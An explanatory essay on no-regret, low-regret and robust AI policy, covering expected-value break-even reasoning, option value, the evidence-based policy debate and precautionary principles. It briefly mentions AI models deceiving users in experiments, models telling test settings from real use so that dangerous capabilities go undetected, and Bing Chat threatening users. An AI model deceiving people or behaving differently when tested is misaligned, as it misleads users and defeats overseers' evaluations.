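# No-regret and robust policy choices under uncertainty about how AI causes harm

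## What are no-regret and robust policies, and what is unknown about AI risks?

A no-regret policy is a measure whose benefits cover its costs even if the danger it addresses turns out not to be real. The term comes from the climate politics of the late 1980s. Two related kinds are low-regret policies, which lose little if the danger is unreal and may gain much if it is real, and robust policies, which do acceptably well across many plausible models of the world but may be best in none. People turn to such policies when they must decide before they know the facts that matter, as they now often must with artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether advanced AI systems could do harm on a very large scale, and those who think so disagree about how the harm would come about. Advocates of a safeguard therefore often defend it as cheap and harmless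 whatever the truth about the danger. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has a list of AI policies it calls low-regret.

### Three kinds of policy

A woman who worries about her heart gives up a parking permit that costs $600 a year and rides to work on a bicycle that costs her $300 a year. She saves $300 a year even if her heart was never in danger, so cycling is a no-regret policy for her.

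A smoke alarm is a low-regret purchase. It costs, say, $20, which a household that never has a fire won't get back, but the loss is small and the possible gain is large. The alarm is not robust, because it does nothing in a flood. A traveller who has no idea what weather to expect follows a robust policy by packing thin layers and a rain jacket. Shorts would be better in a heatwave and a parka would be better in snow, but the layers are adequate in either.

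Regret here means the difference between what an option yields in a given state of the world and what the best option would have yielded in that state. Suppose a smoke alarm costs $20, and a kitchen fire does $50,000 of damage in a house without one and $5,000 in a house with one. If a fire breaks out, the household without an alarm loses $50,000 when it could have lost $5,020, so its regret is $44,980. If no fire breaks out, the household with the alarm has a regret of $20. Two rules for choosing without probabilities both favour the alarm: maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, and minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

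By this measure even a no-regret policy can carry some regret. If the cyclist's heart is sound and a bus pass would have cost her $200 a year, she has spent $100 more than she had to. The label promises only that a measure beats doing nothing. Something better may still have been on offer. ("No-regret learning" in machine learning is a different idea: it refers to algorithms whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight.)

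### The climate origin of "no regrets"

In early 1989 James Baker, the US Secretary of State, spoke to a working group of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. He argued that governments could probably not afford to wait until scientists had resolved every uncertainty, and should start with steps "already justified on grounds other than climate change". Hecht and Tirpak's *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* lists his examples as reducing chlorofluorocarbons (the chemicals that damage the ozone layer), improving energy efficiency, and replanting forests. The Los Angeles Times, in *40-Nation Environmental Panel*, also reported his condition that the first steps be justified on their own merits.

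"No regrets" became official US policy under the first President Bush, and Gray and Rivkin (1991) presented the administration's proposals in *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy*. Hecht and Tirpak, who both worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, describe it as one of three American principles in the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, along with covering all greenhouse gases and keeping targets non-binding. They attribute the phrase to doubt about the science, but officials were just as unsure about costs. In 1990 the president's economic advisers estimated that switching to cleaner energy could cost from $800 billion to $3.6 trillion by 2100. In 1991 a congressional research office concluded that the country could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 30% within 25 years at minimal cost.

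The administration refused binding targets to the end. "No regrets" gave officials a reason to take the steps that were worthwhile anyway, but also to decline the rest.

The IPCC's *Glossary* (2020), an online copy of the glossary to its 2007 assessment, gives the definition that later became standard. An option is no-regret if its benefits equal or exceed its costs to society, "excluding the benefits of avoided climate change". For home insulation, an analyst would count the lower heating bills and cleaner local air but not the effect on the climate. Vanuatu's climate advisory board, NAB, calls such options "measures worth doing anyway". The meaning of "low regrets" is less settled. In the IPCC's *WGII AR5 Glossary* (2014), it means a policy with net benefits under the current climate and across a range of future ones, which is close to what "robust" means here.

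Whether any such free gains exist was long disputed, because if insulation pays for itself, owners should have installed it already. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, a passage in its 2001 assessment, explains the dispute using the production frontier, a curve that shows the most an economy can produce at each level of emissions cuts. An economy below the curve is wasting something and can cut emissions and grow richer at once, while an economy on the curve wastes nothing, so every further cut reduces output. Bottom-up studies, which examine technologies sector by sector, mostly assume that the economy is below the curve. Top-down models of the whole economy assume that it is on the curve, so the results of both approaches largely reflect their starting assumptions.

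There are reasons to think that real economies sit below the curve. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives three:

- Markets fail in ordinary ways, for instance when buyers lack information about running costs.
- Climate measures have side benefits, such as less air pollution, that no market pays for.
- A government can use the revenue from a carbon tax to lower other taxes that do economic damage, the so-called double dividend.

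Critics of the double dividend reply that a government ought to remove damaging taxes anyway, so climate policy cannot claim the credit.

From its review of sector studies, the IPCC estimated that emissions in 2030 could be cut by about 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent at a net benefit, much of it in buildings, and by another 7 billion at less than $20 a tonne. The first figure is probably too high because, as the IPCC concedes, costing studies have usually left out some of the external costs and some of the costs of implementing a policy. The top-down models are not evidence against free gains, though, because they assume from the start that there is no waste. Some free gains very likely exist, but their size is uncertain. As the IPCC points out, a no-regret policy also requires an intervention that corrects the underlying failure for less than the correction is worth. Free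 gains may also fall well short of what is needed. The IPCC observed that emissions kept rising in most projections, so zero-cost options would not bring them down without deliberate policy.

Anyone who calls an AI measure "no-regret" in this strict sense must likewise name side benefits that would cover its cost even if AI posed no danger, and explain why nobody has collected those benefits already. If they succeed, the measure is worth taking regardless of the argument about AI. Measures that fall short of this standard are harder to judge, because their worth depends on facts about the danger that nobody has.

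### Three unknowns

People debating AI risk often confuse three separate questions, which are whether AI is dangerous, what kind of harm it could cause, and whether safeguards against that harm would work. A homeowner faces similar questions when a neighbour tells her that her house is unsafe. The neighbour may be wrong. If he is right, the threat could be fire, gas or flood. If it is fire, the alarm in the hall may or may not wake anyone.

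*Is the danger real?* Nobody knows whether AI systems will ever cause a disaster on the scale of a major pandemic.

One unknown is the risk mechanism, the causal route by which an AI system would bring about a harm. A disaster might start with a small defect in one model that spreads to every product built on it, with errors that compound as new models train on the output of old ones, or with a fault in an AI system that controls a data centre's water supply. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) describe these possibilities in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, reasoning largely from similarities between AI and other systems with many interacting parts, such as power networks and financial markets. This approach is useful for finding routes to harm that deserve attention, but it doesn't show how probable they are or whether the list is complete.

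A measure's causal efficacy is whether, and how much, it reduces the harm it targets. This can be uncertain even when the mechanism behind the harm is well understood. For example, a rule could require people to review the decisions of a widely used AI trading tool, but the reviewers may be unable to keep up with so many users and markets. Kolt and colleagues raise this doubt about manual oversight in general, and suggest that automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks.

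People easily mistake evidence on one of these questions for evidence on another. An experiment in which an AI model deceives its users makes one mechanism of harm more credible, but it does not show whether a licensing scheme would help. If a critic shows that one catastrophe scenario is far-fetched, AI may still be dangerous through another mechanism.

The three kinds of policy depend on these questions to different degrees. A no-regret policy is worth adopting whatever the answers are, because its side benefits alone justify it. A low-regret policy risks only a small loss whatever the answers are, but it delivers its large gain only if the danger is real, the measure addresses the actual mechanism, and the measure works. A robust policy mainly protects against a wrong guess about the mechanism.

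*Backfire* occurs when a measure increases the harm it was meant to reduce or causes another, as when a homeowner trusts her new alarm and leaves candles burning. A *package* is a set of measures that she adopts or rejects together, such as an alarm, an extinguisher and a rope ladder. The *marginal test* is to ask what one measure adds to those already in place; a second alarm adds little to the first. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several safeguards at once for a single reason, such as a power cut that disables two alarms running on mains power. Two AI safeguards that rely on similar models may also fail together because, as Kolt and colleagues note, an attack that defeats one model can carry over to others of similar design.

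The owner could also pay an electrician to inspect the wiring before she buys anything. The *value of information* is how much better she can expect her choice to be with the inspection's findings than without them. If she would buy the same alarm whatever the electrician found, the inspection has no value for that decision.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

Ignorance comes in degrees, and the degree affects which decision methods can be used. *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström, 2021) starts from the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. In a decision under risk, the chooser knows the probability of each outcome, as with a fair die, while under uncertainty the probabilities are unknown or do not exist. The phrase "AI risk" uses "risk" in its everyday sense of danger, and nobody has such probabilities for it.

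Knight's uncertainty can usefully be divided into ambiguity and deep uncertainty. Under *ambiguity*, the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, as when someone draws from a bag of red and black marbles in an unknown mix. Under *deep uncertainty*, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the values. In the marble example, nobody would be sure what is in the bag, and people would disagree about which colour wins. Nordström uses "great" uncertainty for cases in which even the options or the boundaries of the problem are unclear. She also reports another use of "ambiguity", for situations in which people frame the same issue differently.

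She gives three reasons for placing AI policy at this far end. First, there is no agreed definition of AI, so policymakers cannot be sure what they are deciding about. Second, even a system with a narrow task can behave in ways its designers did not foresee, and nobody can test it in every setting where it might run. Third, the technology may change faster than rules can follow. Her argument covers only narrow systems in public services, though she says some of it could apply to more general AI. She also says that some technologies are more predictable than others, and that better batteries give policymakers less to worry about than agricultural biotechnology does. Kolt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI governance as a whole, arguing that neither engineers nor officials can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause.

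The three unknowns involve different degrees of uncertainty. Whether a disaster of a given size will happen by a given year is closer to ambiguity, because there are two outcomes and no agreed odds. The mechanism is deeply uncertain, because the list of candidates is open-ended. Causal efficacy can fall anywhere from ordinary risk to deep uncertainty. Engineers can test a filter against a known type of attack thousands of times and measure how often it fails, which makes its efficacy a matter of ordinary risk, at least for attacks like the ones they tried. They cannot run such a test for a mechanism that nobody has described.

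This limits what research can do before a decision. Nordström, following a classification by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, separates uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about what is possible at all. More information may resolve the first but might not resolve the second. A government that funds more testing can therefore expect to learn a good deal about measures against known mechanisms of harm, but much less about whether those mechanisms are the important ones.

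## When is a cheap measure worth taking if nobody knows whether it works?

If a measure's side benefits do not cover its cost, only its chance of preventing harm can justify it. The standard way to assess this is to calculate expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Nobody has reliable probabilities for AI disasters, but the calculation is still worth doing because it shows which guesses matter and how wrong they would have to be to change the decision.

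### The break-even condition

Suppose a government is considering a safety rule for AI companies. The rule costs *c* whatever happens. With probability *p* it averts a loss of size *D*, and with probability *q* it backfires and causes a loss of size *B*. On average it saves *p* × *D* and does damage of *q* × *B*, so it is worth adopting when

*pD* > *c* + *qB*

Suppose the rule costs $1 million, might avert a loss of $1 billion, and would do $100 million of damage if it backfired. If the chance of averting the loss is 0.5%, the expected saving is $5 million. With a 2% chance of backfire, the cost and expected damage total $3 million, so the rule gains $2 million on average. With a 5% chance, they total $6 million, so it loses $1 million on average. The rule breaks even at a 4% chance of backfire.

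An official could truthfully call the rule "unlikely to cause harm" in both cases, but it is also unlikely to help, since it averts the loss only one time in 200. A low chance of harm is therefore informative only when compared with the chance of helping, which for a speculative safeguard may be just as low or lower. The size of the harm matters too. The government can accept a chance of backfire up to eight times the chance of success only because a backfire costs a tenth as much as the loss. If the rule could itself cause the full $1,000 million loss, say by pushing dangerous work to a less careful company, the chance of that would have to stay below 0.4%.

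The 0.5% comes from multiplying guesses about the three unknowns. The guesses might be a 10% chance that the danger is real, a 25% chance that it works through the mechanism the rule addresses, and a 20% chance that the rule then stops it. A critic who halves each guess gets 0.06%, and the expected saving drops to about $0.6 million, which is less than the rule costs even if it can never backfire. Few people could say why 20% is a better guess than 10%, so two reasonable officials can easily disagree about whether to adopt the rule.

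### What a low price leaves out

The $1 million excludes any hidden costs of the rule. In the favourable case, with a 2% chance of backfire, another $2 million in hidden costs would eliminate the gain.

A measure that costs little money can still take up much of the limited time that regulators and safety engineers have. An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that, across the AI safety debate, talk of extinction and of AI systems with their own aims has diverted time from more likely harms, in which people misuse the technology. The essay was written by two people who say they have no special expertise in AI, and it doesn't measure how much attention has moved. Still, anyone who proposes a safeguard against a remote danger should say who would run it and what work they would give up to do so.

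A rule can pass the break-even test and still be worse than another the government could have chosen. If the same staff could run a different rule worth $3 million, choosing the one worth $2 million leaves the public $1 million worse off.

False reassurance can be more expensive than either, because the rule could make people confident enough to drop a check that would have prevented the disaster. If the chance of this is 0.2% and the disaster would cost $1,000 million, the expected loss is $2 million, which cancels the gain. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

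AI developers face a similar temptation when a model passes its safety tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It also reports that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. A testing requirement may still be a good idea, but its backfire term should include the decisions people will base on a pass. Past safety measures that did harm are another reason not to assume that *q* is close to zero.

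### Testing before acting

The government might do better to find out more first. If a perfect test could reveal whether the rule will avert the loss, backfire or do nothing, the government would adopt the rule only in the 0.5% of cases where it helps. Before paying for the test, its expected gain would be 0.5% × ($1,000 million − $1 million), or about $5 million. Acting now is worth $2 million, so the value of information, which is the most the government should pay for the test, is about $3 million.

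The danger may grow while the test is running, though. If half of the avoidable loss can no longer be prevented by the time the results come in, the gain from testing first falls to about $2.5 million. That is still slightly more than the gain from acting now, but a test costing more than half a million dollars would no longer be worth it. If more than about 60% could no longer be prevented, acting now would be better than waiting for even a free and perfect test.

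A realistic test would detect only backfires. A trial of the rule at a few companies can show whether they evade it or move work out of sight, but not whether the rule would have stopped a disaster that has never happened. With such a test, the government would adopt the rule in the 98% of cases where no backfire turns up, and would expect to gain about $4 million. If waiting for the test means losing the chance to prevent half the avoidable loss, the expected gain falls to about $1.5 million, which is less than the $2 million from acting at once.

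The expected gains, in millions of dollars and rounded to the nearest half, are:

| Choice | 2% chance of backfire | 5% chance of backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | 2 | −1 |
| Perfect test first, nothing lost by waiting | 5 | 5 |
| Perfect test first, half the avoidable loss forfeited | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Test for backfires only, nothing lost by waiting | 4 | 4 |
| Test for backfires only, half the avoidable loss forfeited | 1.5 | 1.5 |

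With a 5% chance of backfire, the government should reject the rule if it cannot test it, but any of these tests would make the rule worth pursuing. So failing the break-even test is often a reason to run a trial rather than drop the idea. Delaying the rule to study it is a poor choice when it already passes the break-even test and its benefit is shrinking every month.

Free information can never hurt someone who maximises expected value, because she can always ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers a cautious chooser who uses a range of plausible probabilities instead of a single set, and judges each option by its lowest expected value across that range, a relative of maximin. By this standard, free information can leave her worse off if she has to act on it, but not if she can disregard it. This matters for testing laws, because a statute that obliges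 a regulator to approve every system that passes a given test removes the freedom to disregard the result, and without that freedom the test can leave a cautious regulator worse off.

### Reversibility and option value

Whether to wait also depends on which mistakes can be undone. Economists worked this out in the 1970s for the destruction of natural areas. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that a government can keep or clear for farming.

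Suppose clearing the forest now yields 80 in the first period and 120 in the second, for a total of 200. Keeping it yields 20 in the first period. In the second, there is an even chance that it yields 300, because the forest holds something valuable such as useful genetic material, or 40, because it does not. Keeping the forest permanently is therefore worth 20 + 170 = 190 on average. An analyst who compares only these two totals will recommend clearing.

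The government's third choice is to keep the forest for now and decide once it knows more. It collects the 20, then keeps the forest if its value is high and clears it if its value is low. This is worth 20 + half of 300 + half of 120, or 230. The extra 30 over the better of the two immediate commitments is the quasi-option value, often just called option value, which is the gain from postponing an irreversible decision until more is known. According to the OECD manual, there is no such gain if the value of the forest will be no clearer later. Quasi-option value is closely related to the value of information, but Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the two are not the same quantity.

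Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974. Henry (1974) developed it independently in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using a ring road through the public forests around Paris as his example. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk for its own sake. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that immediate development can still be the best choice, because option value is only one of the things to weigh; if clearing the forest at once were worth 250, for example, the government should clear it.

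Opponents and supporters of early AI regulation both sometimes appeal to irreversibility. Both can be right, because the money spent on regulation and the harm from AI may each be impossible to recover or undo. Early in the climate debate, opponents of emissions cuts said that waiting would avoid sinking money into controls that might prove needless. But warming is also hard to reverse, and it continues while governments wait. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) describes how permanent damage favours more protection while sunk costs favour less.

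*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a small model that shows when each side wins. A planner chooses what share of emissions to cut. The cost of cutting is a coefficient θ times the square of that share, and the remaining emissions do damage in proportion to climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Sensitivity is uncertain. A planner who waits can learn more about it and fit the cut to what she learns, but late cuts cost more, so the coefficient rises from θ to θ + η. Rearranging the model's formula gives a simple rule. Acting now is better when

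η/θ > (variance removed by learning) / (average sensitivity)²

Suppose the average estimate is 3°C with a standard deviation of 1°C, and that waiting would remove the uncertainty completely. The right-hand side is then 1/9. If delay raised the cost of the same cut by more than about 11%, waiting would not be worthwhile even if it brought perfect knowledge. The model is crude because it doesn't let a planner who acts now revise her choice later. Allowing revisions would only strengthen the case for starting early. According to the research the paper cites, the penalty for delay usually outweighs the gain from learning under realistic assumptions about the climate. AI policy has no agreed equivalent of climate sensitivity, so that result does not automatically apply to it.

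The logic carries over, and it favours early action most clearly when the danger is permanent and the measure is temporary. Delaying the release of an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download and run, comes close to this case. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall such a model and that users can strip out its safeguards more easily than those of a closed one. A government that asks for a three-month delay can still allow the release afterwards, but it cannot undo a release that proves to be a mistake. The delay does have a downside, because open models have large benefits for research and for people with few resources, but only three months of those benefits are lost.

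Kolt and colleagues make a related point about timing, using border closures in a pandemic as an example. Closing borders early may contain the disease, but governments have to decide with poor information. By the time they have good information, closures may achieve little, so the case for intervening can weaken as the evidence improves. Kolt and colleagues suggest that something similar may be true of AI systems that spread quickly and set off chains of failures.

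It is harder to say which measures are reversible. A ban on a whole line of research may break up teams that take years to rebuild, and a new agency acquires staff and supporters who will defend it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies decide when to adopt AI, cites earlier work on investment which warns that not every step-by-step decision preserves an option. To preserve one, there must be a real right to proceed or stop, a limit on what can go wrong in the meantime, and an actual decision at the end. By that standard, an expiry date makes a rule reversible only if the legislature would really let the rule lapse. According to the same paper, a company that waits keeps its freedom but builds no ability of its own, while a pilot costs a little and leaves the company better prepared for the later decision.

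### Can invented probabilities justify anything?

A well-known objection to this arithmetic is that if the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of averting it will outweigh any ordinary cost. Eight billion people are alive today, so a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction saves eight lives on average. An advocate who also counts future generations can make the figure as large as she likes. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising a fantastic reward.

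The numbers in the story are made up, and critics say the same of estimates of AI catastrophe. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts these estimates with the work of John Graunt, a merchant who went through London's parish death records in 1662 and calculated that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but no such records exist for the end of the world. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that there are no past data for calibrating estimates of the danger from human-level AI, so making such estimates is not meaningful.

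It can be reasonable to act on a small probability. The $20 smoke alarm from the earlier example pays for itself if the chance of a fire during its life is greater than about 1 in 2,250. Nobody thinks the buyer has fallen for a trick, because insurers know how often houses burn. The one-in-a-billion figure is objectionable because the speaker had no evidence for it and could have said one in a trillion with equal confidence.

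A first defence of the method is that opponents can invent probabilities too. If an advocate may claim a one-in-a-billion chance that her rule prevents extinction, an opponent may claim the same chance that it causes extinction, perhaps by handing the lead to a reckless developer. The two terms cancel, leaving only the rule's cost. Invented probabilities therefore can't justify any measure, since anyone can change the result by inventing another. This protects the government from the mugger, but it is little help to someone with a serious proposal.

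It is more useful for the government to calculate how high the chance of averting the loss must be to justify the rule than to estimate the actual chance. If the chance of backfire is 2%, the rule needs a 0.3% chance of averting the loss. People who could never agree on an estimate may still agree that the chance is well above 0.3%, or well below it. This also answers those who refuse to use probabilities at all, since a government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were below 0.3%.

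The Breakthrough Journal essay rightly asks people to examine the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind seemingly precise estimates. When an estimate is broken into steps, like the 10%, 25% and 20% behind the 0.5%, critics can dispute each step. They might show that the mechanism is implausible or that the rule is easy to evade. A single figure for "doom" has no separate steps to dispute, and it leaves out whether the rule would help.

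The probabilities are still unreliable. The rule in the example is no longer worth its cost if its chance of success is 0.25% rather than 0.5%, and nobody can estimate such chances to within a factor of two. Expected value can settle cases where the benefits are many times larger than the costs, or far smaller. In the many cases in between, it mostly shows what people disagree about, and some people prefer decision rules that don't use probabilities, such as maximin or minimax regret.

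### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

How much evidence a government should have before it acts has become a political dispute. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had made the same objection in an open letter. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted regulators to wait until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, most of them academics, takes the more qualified position that if policymakers want "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risk should meet a high standard.

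Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects comes slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Either mistake may be irreversible, because a government may be unable to remove an entrenched measure or undo harm that occurred while it waited. Their review, which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, makes no policy recommendations.

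Casper and colleagues respond to the calls for evidence by arguing that setting a high bar can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. They start with biases in what researchers know. Some harms are easier to measure than others, and a harm without precedent leaves no data until it happens. Companies also decide what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publicly explaining the cause. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers they find, because a court might later read the document.

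They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by demanding more proof, and that five of *A Path*'s seventeen authors had business affiliations in the AI industry that the article did not disclose. Readers of a political article should know about such ties, but the ties don't affect whether its argument is correct. The history of tobacco shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but people can abuse most reasonable demands, so that history doesn't settle whether the argument is correct either.

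Their better argument rests on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and government institutes to study the risks. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had at least partly adopted fourteen of the fifteen, while the United States had fully adopted only one, an institute.

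In the theory of option value, Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, where information arrives whether or not a project goes ahead, from dependent learning, where only going ahead produces it. Biologists can study the plants in a forest without anyone clearing it, but an oil company may have to drill a few exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. The case for taking some action is stronger when learning is dependent, though the right amount depends on how quickly further action yields less new information.

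Only some evidence about AI will appear without government action. Academics can study released models without any new law, but what went wrong inside a company, or how a model behaved in an unpublished test, will stay unknown unless someone makes the company report it. A government that waits for this second kind of evidence gains little, because it will know little more next year. A reporting duty that covers only the largest developers could produce most of the useful information.

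The break-even condition counts the value of the evidence, *V*, as a benefit, so a measure is worth taking when *pD* + *V* > *c* + *qB*. The rule with a 5% chance of backfire loses $1 million on its own. Suppose it also requires companies to report incidents, and the reports have a 60% chance of revealing in time whether a later rule would backfire. In the earlier example, with a 2% chance of backfire and nothing lost by waiting, that knowledge was worth about $2 million. The reports then add $1.2 million, turning the rule's loss into a gain of $0.2 million. A measure can therefore be worth taking mainly for the evidence it produces, even if it prevents little harm.

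Casper and colleagues overstate how easily such measures can be justified. They argue that the worst result of a badly aimed registration rule is some needless paperwork, which is negligible next to the large-scale risks from AI. But registration removes none of those risks. The paperwork should be weighed against what the government would do differently with the register, which may be a lot or nothing. The rule could also do harm beyond the paperwork, because a thick file of risk assessments can reassure people without good reason.

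They also answer two objections. The first is that fifteen duties would burden developers. They reply that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding ones voluntarily. This reduces the burden of the rules but also their benefit, because a law that requires what companies already do adds only enforcement and comparability. The second objection is that reporting duties will gradually lead to heavier regulation. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how a democracy ought to work. That is mostly convincing, though they overlook the possibility that an agency built to collect reports will look for reasons to do more.

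The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. *A Path* asks for a high standard of evidence only when policy is highly committal. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it also calls for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though without saying what regulators should do about them. Option value is itself a reason to require stronger evidence for costlier and more permanent measures. The two camps still disagree about whether companies should have to supply the evidence or may choose to.

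Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI policy has ways of producing evidence and a few ways of summarising it, but no way of forming a scientific consensus, meaning general agreement among experts based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, lead this work using methods from the IPCC, whose contributors argue until they agree and, when they cannot, report their disagreements on a fixed scale of likelihood. Such a body could narrow the range of reasonable guesses for *p* and *q*, but it would have difficulty keeping up with AI. The IPCC has produced six assessments in 37 years. Bengio and colleagues found that within about a year the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably finish had grown from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour, so a consensus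 that took five years to form would describe systems no longer in use.

Evidence is also useful only if it can change a decision. Kolt and colleagues observe that several prominent frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, allow for revision but don't specify what information should prompt it. It is unclear, for instance, what the EU would have to learn before adding a system to its list of high-risk uses or removing one. They don't consider this necessarily a defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every case. But it is a more serious weakness in a measure that a government adopts mainly to produce evidence. If no official would act differently whatever the reports contained, *V* is zero, and only the harm the measure prevents can justify it.

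## What does the precautionary principle permit?

Under the precautionary principle, governments should guard against serious dangers before anyone has proved they are real. The principle has appeared in environmental agreements since the 1980s. Its supporters point to substances such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease until it was too late to prevent much of the damage. The principle has many versions, which differ on how to treat a measure that is cheap but may not work.

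Suppose a government wants AI companies to add an emergency shut-off to their largest models, at a cost of $1 million. Nobody knows whether the models are dangerous, or whether the shut-off would stop a dangerous one.

### The Rio and Wingspread versions

Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* is an often-quoted version of the precautionary principle. Where damage could be serious or irreversible, it bars governments from citing a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A minister therefore cannot postpone the shut-off merely because scientists have yet to prove that the models are dangerous. She can still reject it for other reasons, because Principle 15 does not oblige her to adopt any particular measure.

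One such reason is the word "cost-effective". A measure is normally cost-effective if it achieves a given result for less money than the alternatives, so the minister needs some idea of what the switch would achieve. A supporter could reply that "lack of full scientific certainty" covers doubt about the remedy too, since the sentence doesn't specify what the uncertainty is about. Even on that possible reading, the minister would still need some reason to think the switch works, because the phrase only removes the demand for *full* certainty. Rio therefore permits the shut-off without requiring it, and her opponents can refuse it in good faith.

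A stronger version came out of a 1998 conference at Wingspread, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met to define the principle. Their statement says that governments should take precautions even if some causes and effects are not fully established, and that whoever proposes an activity bears the burden of proof. Critics have objected that nobody can prove with certainty that something is safe, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* argues that this misreads the principle, which requires the proponent to show safety only up to some threshold. The burden of proof also affects research, because a company that has to show its product is safe has a reason to study it, whereas a company whose product is presumed safe may prefer not to.

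Shifting the burden of proof works best when the precaution is to withhold permission. A regulator who keeps a model off the market until its maker shows it is safe doesn't need to know how the model might do harm, but she must be able to enforce the ban. With the shut-off, by contrast, the model runs and everyone relies on the switch. Wingspread requires some precaution but not the shut-off specifically, and it also requires officials to examine all the alternatives, including no action. A strict regulator could decide that an untested switch doesn't justify letting the model run.

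The risk researcher Terje Aven has proposed a version of the precautionary principle under which people must either take precautions or give up the activity. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out that he does not restrict the precautions to cost-effective measures. His version would let the government buy a far more expensive switch, but the government would still have to decide whether a switch that may do nothing counts as a precaution.

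### Doubt about the danger and doubt about the remedy

The Rio and Wingspread texts responded to doubt about whether a danger was real. For years people disputed whether asbestos was harmful, but nobody disputed that a factory could protect its workers by not using it, so regulators knew what to do once they accepted the danger. With AI, they could accept the danger and still not know which measure would help.

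The philosopher Daniel Steel, who has made the fullest historical case for precaution, argues that governments have repeatedly caused serious, lasting harm by delaying action on emerging threats. He also examined the cases that critics call excessive precaution. In many of them no regulation had taken effect, and in most of the rest the regulation was mild and easy to undo, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. This is good evidence that governments tend to wait too long when a danger is uncertain, but it does not show that an untested remedy is likely to work.

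Some versions of the principle address the remedy as well as the threat. David Resnik's version calls for "reasonable measures" against plausible and serious threats, and effectiveness is one of his criteria for reasonableness. But he does not treat any of these criteria as strictly necessary, so doubt about whether the shut-off would work counts against it without ruling it out.

Alan Randall goes further, arguing that the evidence for a threat, its seriousness and the strength of the remedy should be in keeping with one another. A remedy should protect people and also produce evidence about the threat and about which remedies work. The more evidence a remedy is likely to produce, the less evidence of danger Randall requires before a government uses it, even if its effectiveness is in doubt. On this view, the case for the shut-off is good if engineers regularly try it on running models and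 report the failures, but weaker if nobody tries it until an emergency.

### Gardiner's core principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner builds his version on maximin, the rule that picks the option with the best worst case. The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recounts Gardiner's example. Someone who chooses option A will either receive $100 or be shot. Someone who chooses option B will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B. Sunstein adds that A might be the better choice if the chance of being shot were one in ten million, so maximin is not a sensible rule for every occasion. Gardiner restricts it to cases that meet four conditions, most of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

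- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- She cares little about anything she could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options she rejects could lead to outcomes she cannot accept.
- The outcomes she considers are realistic.

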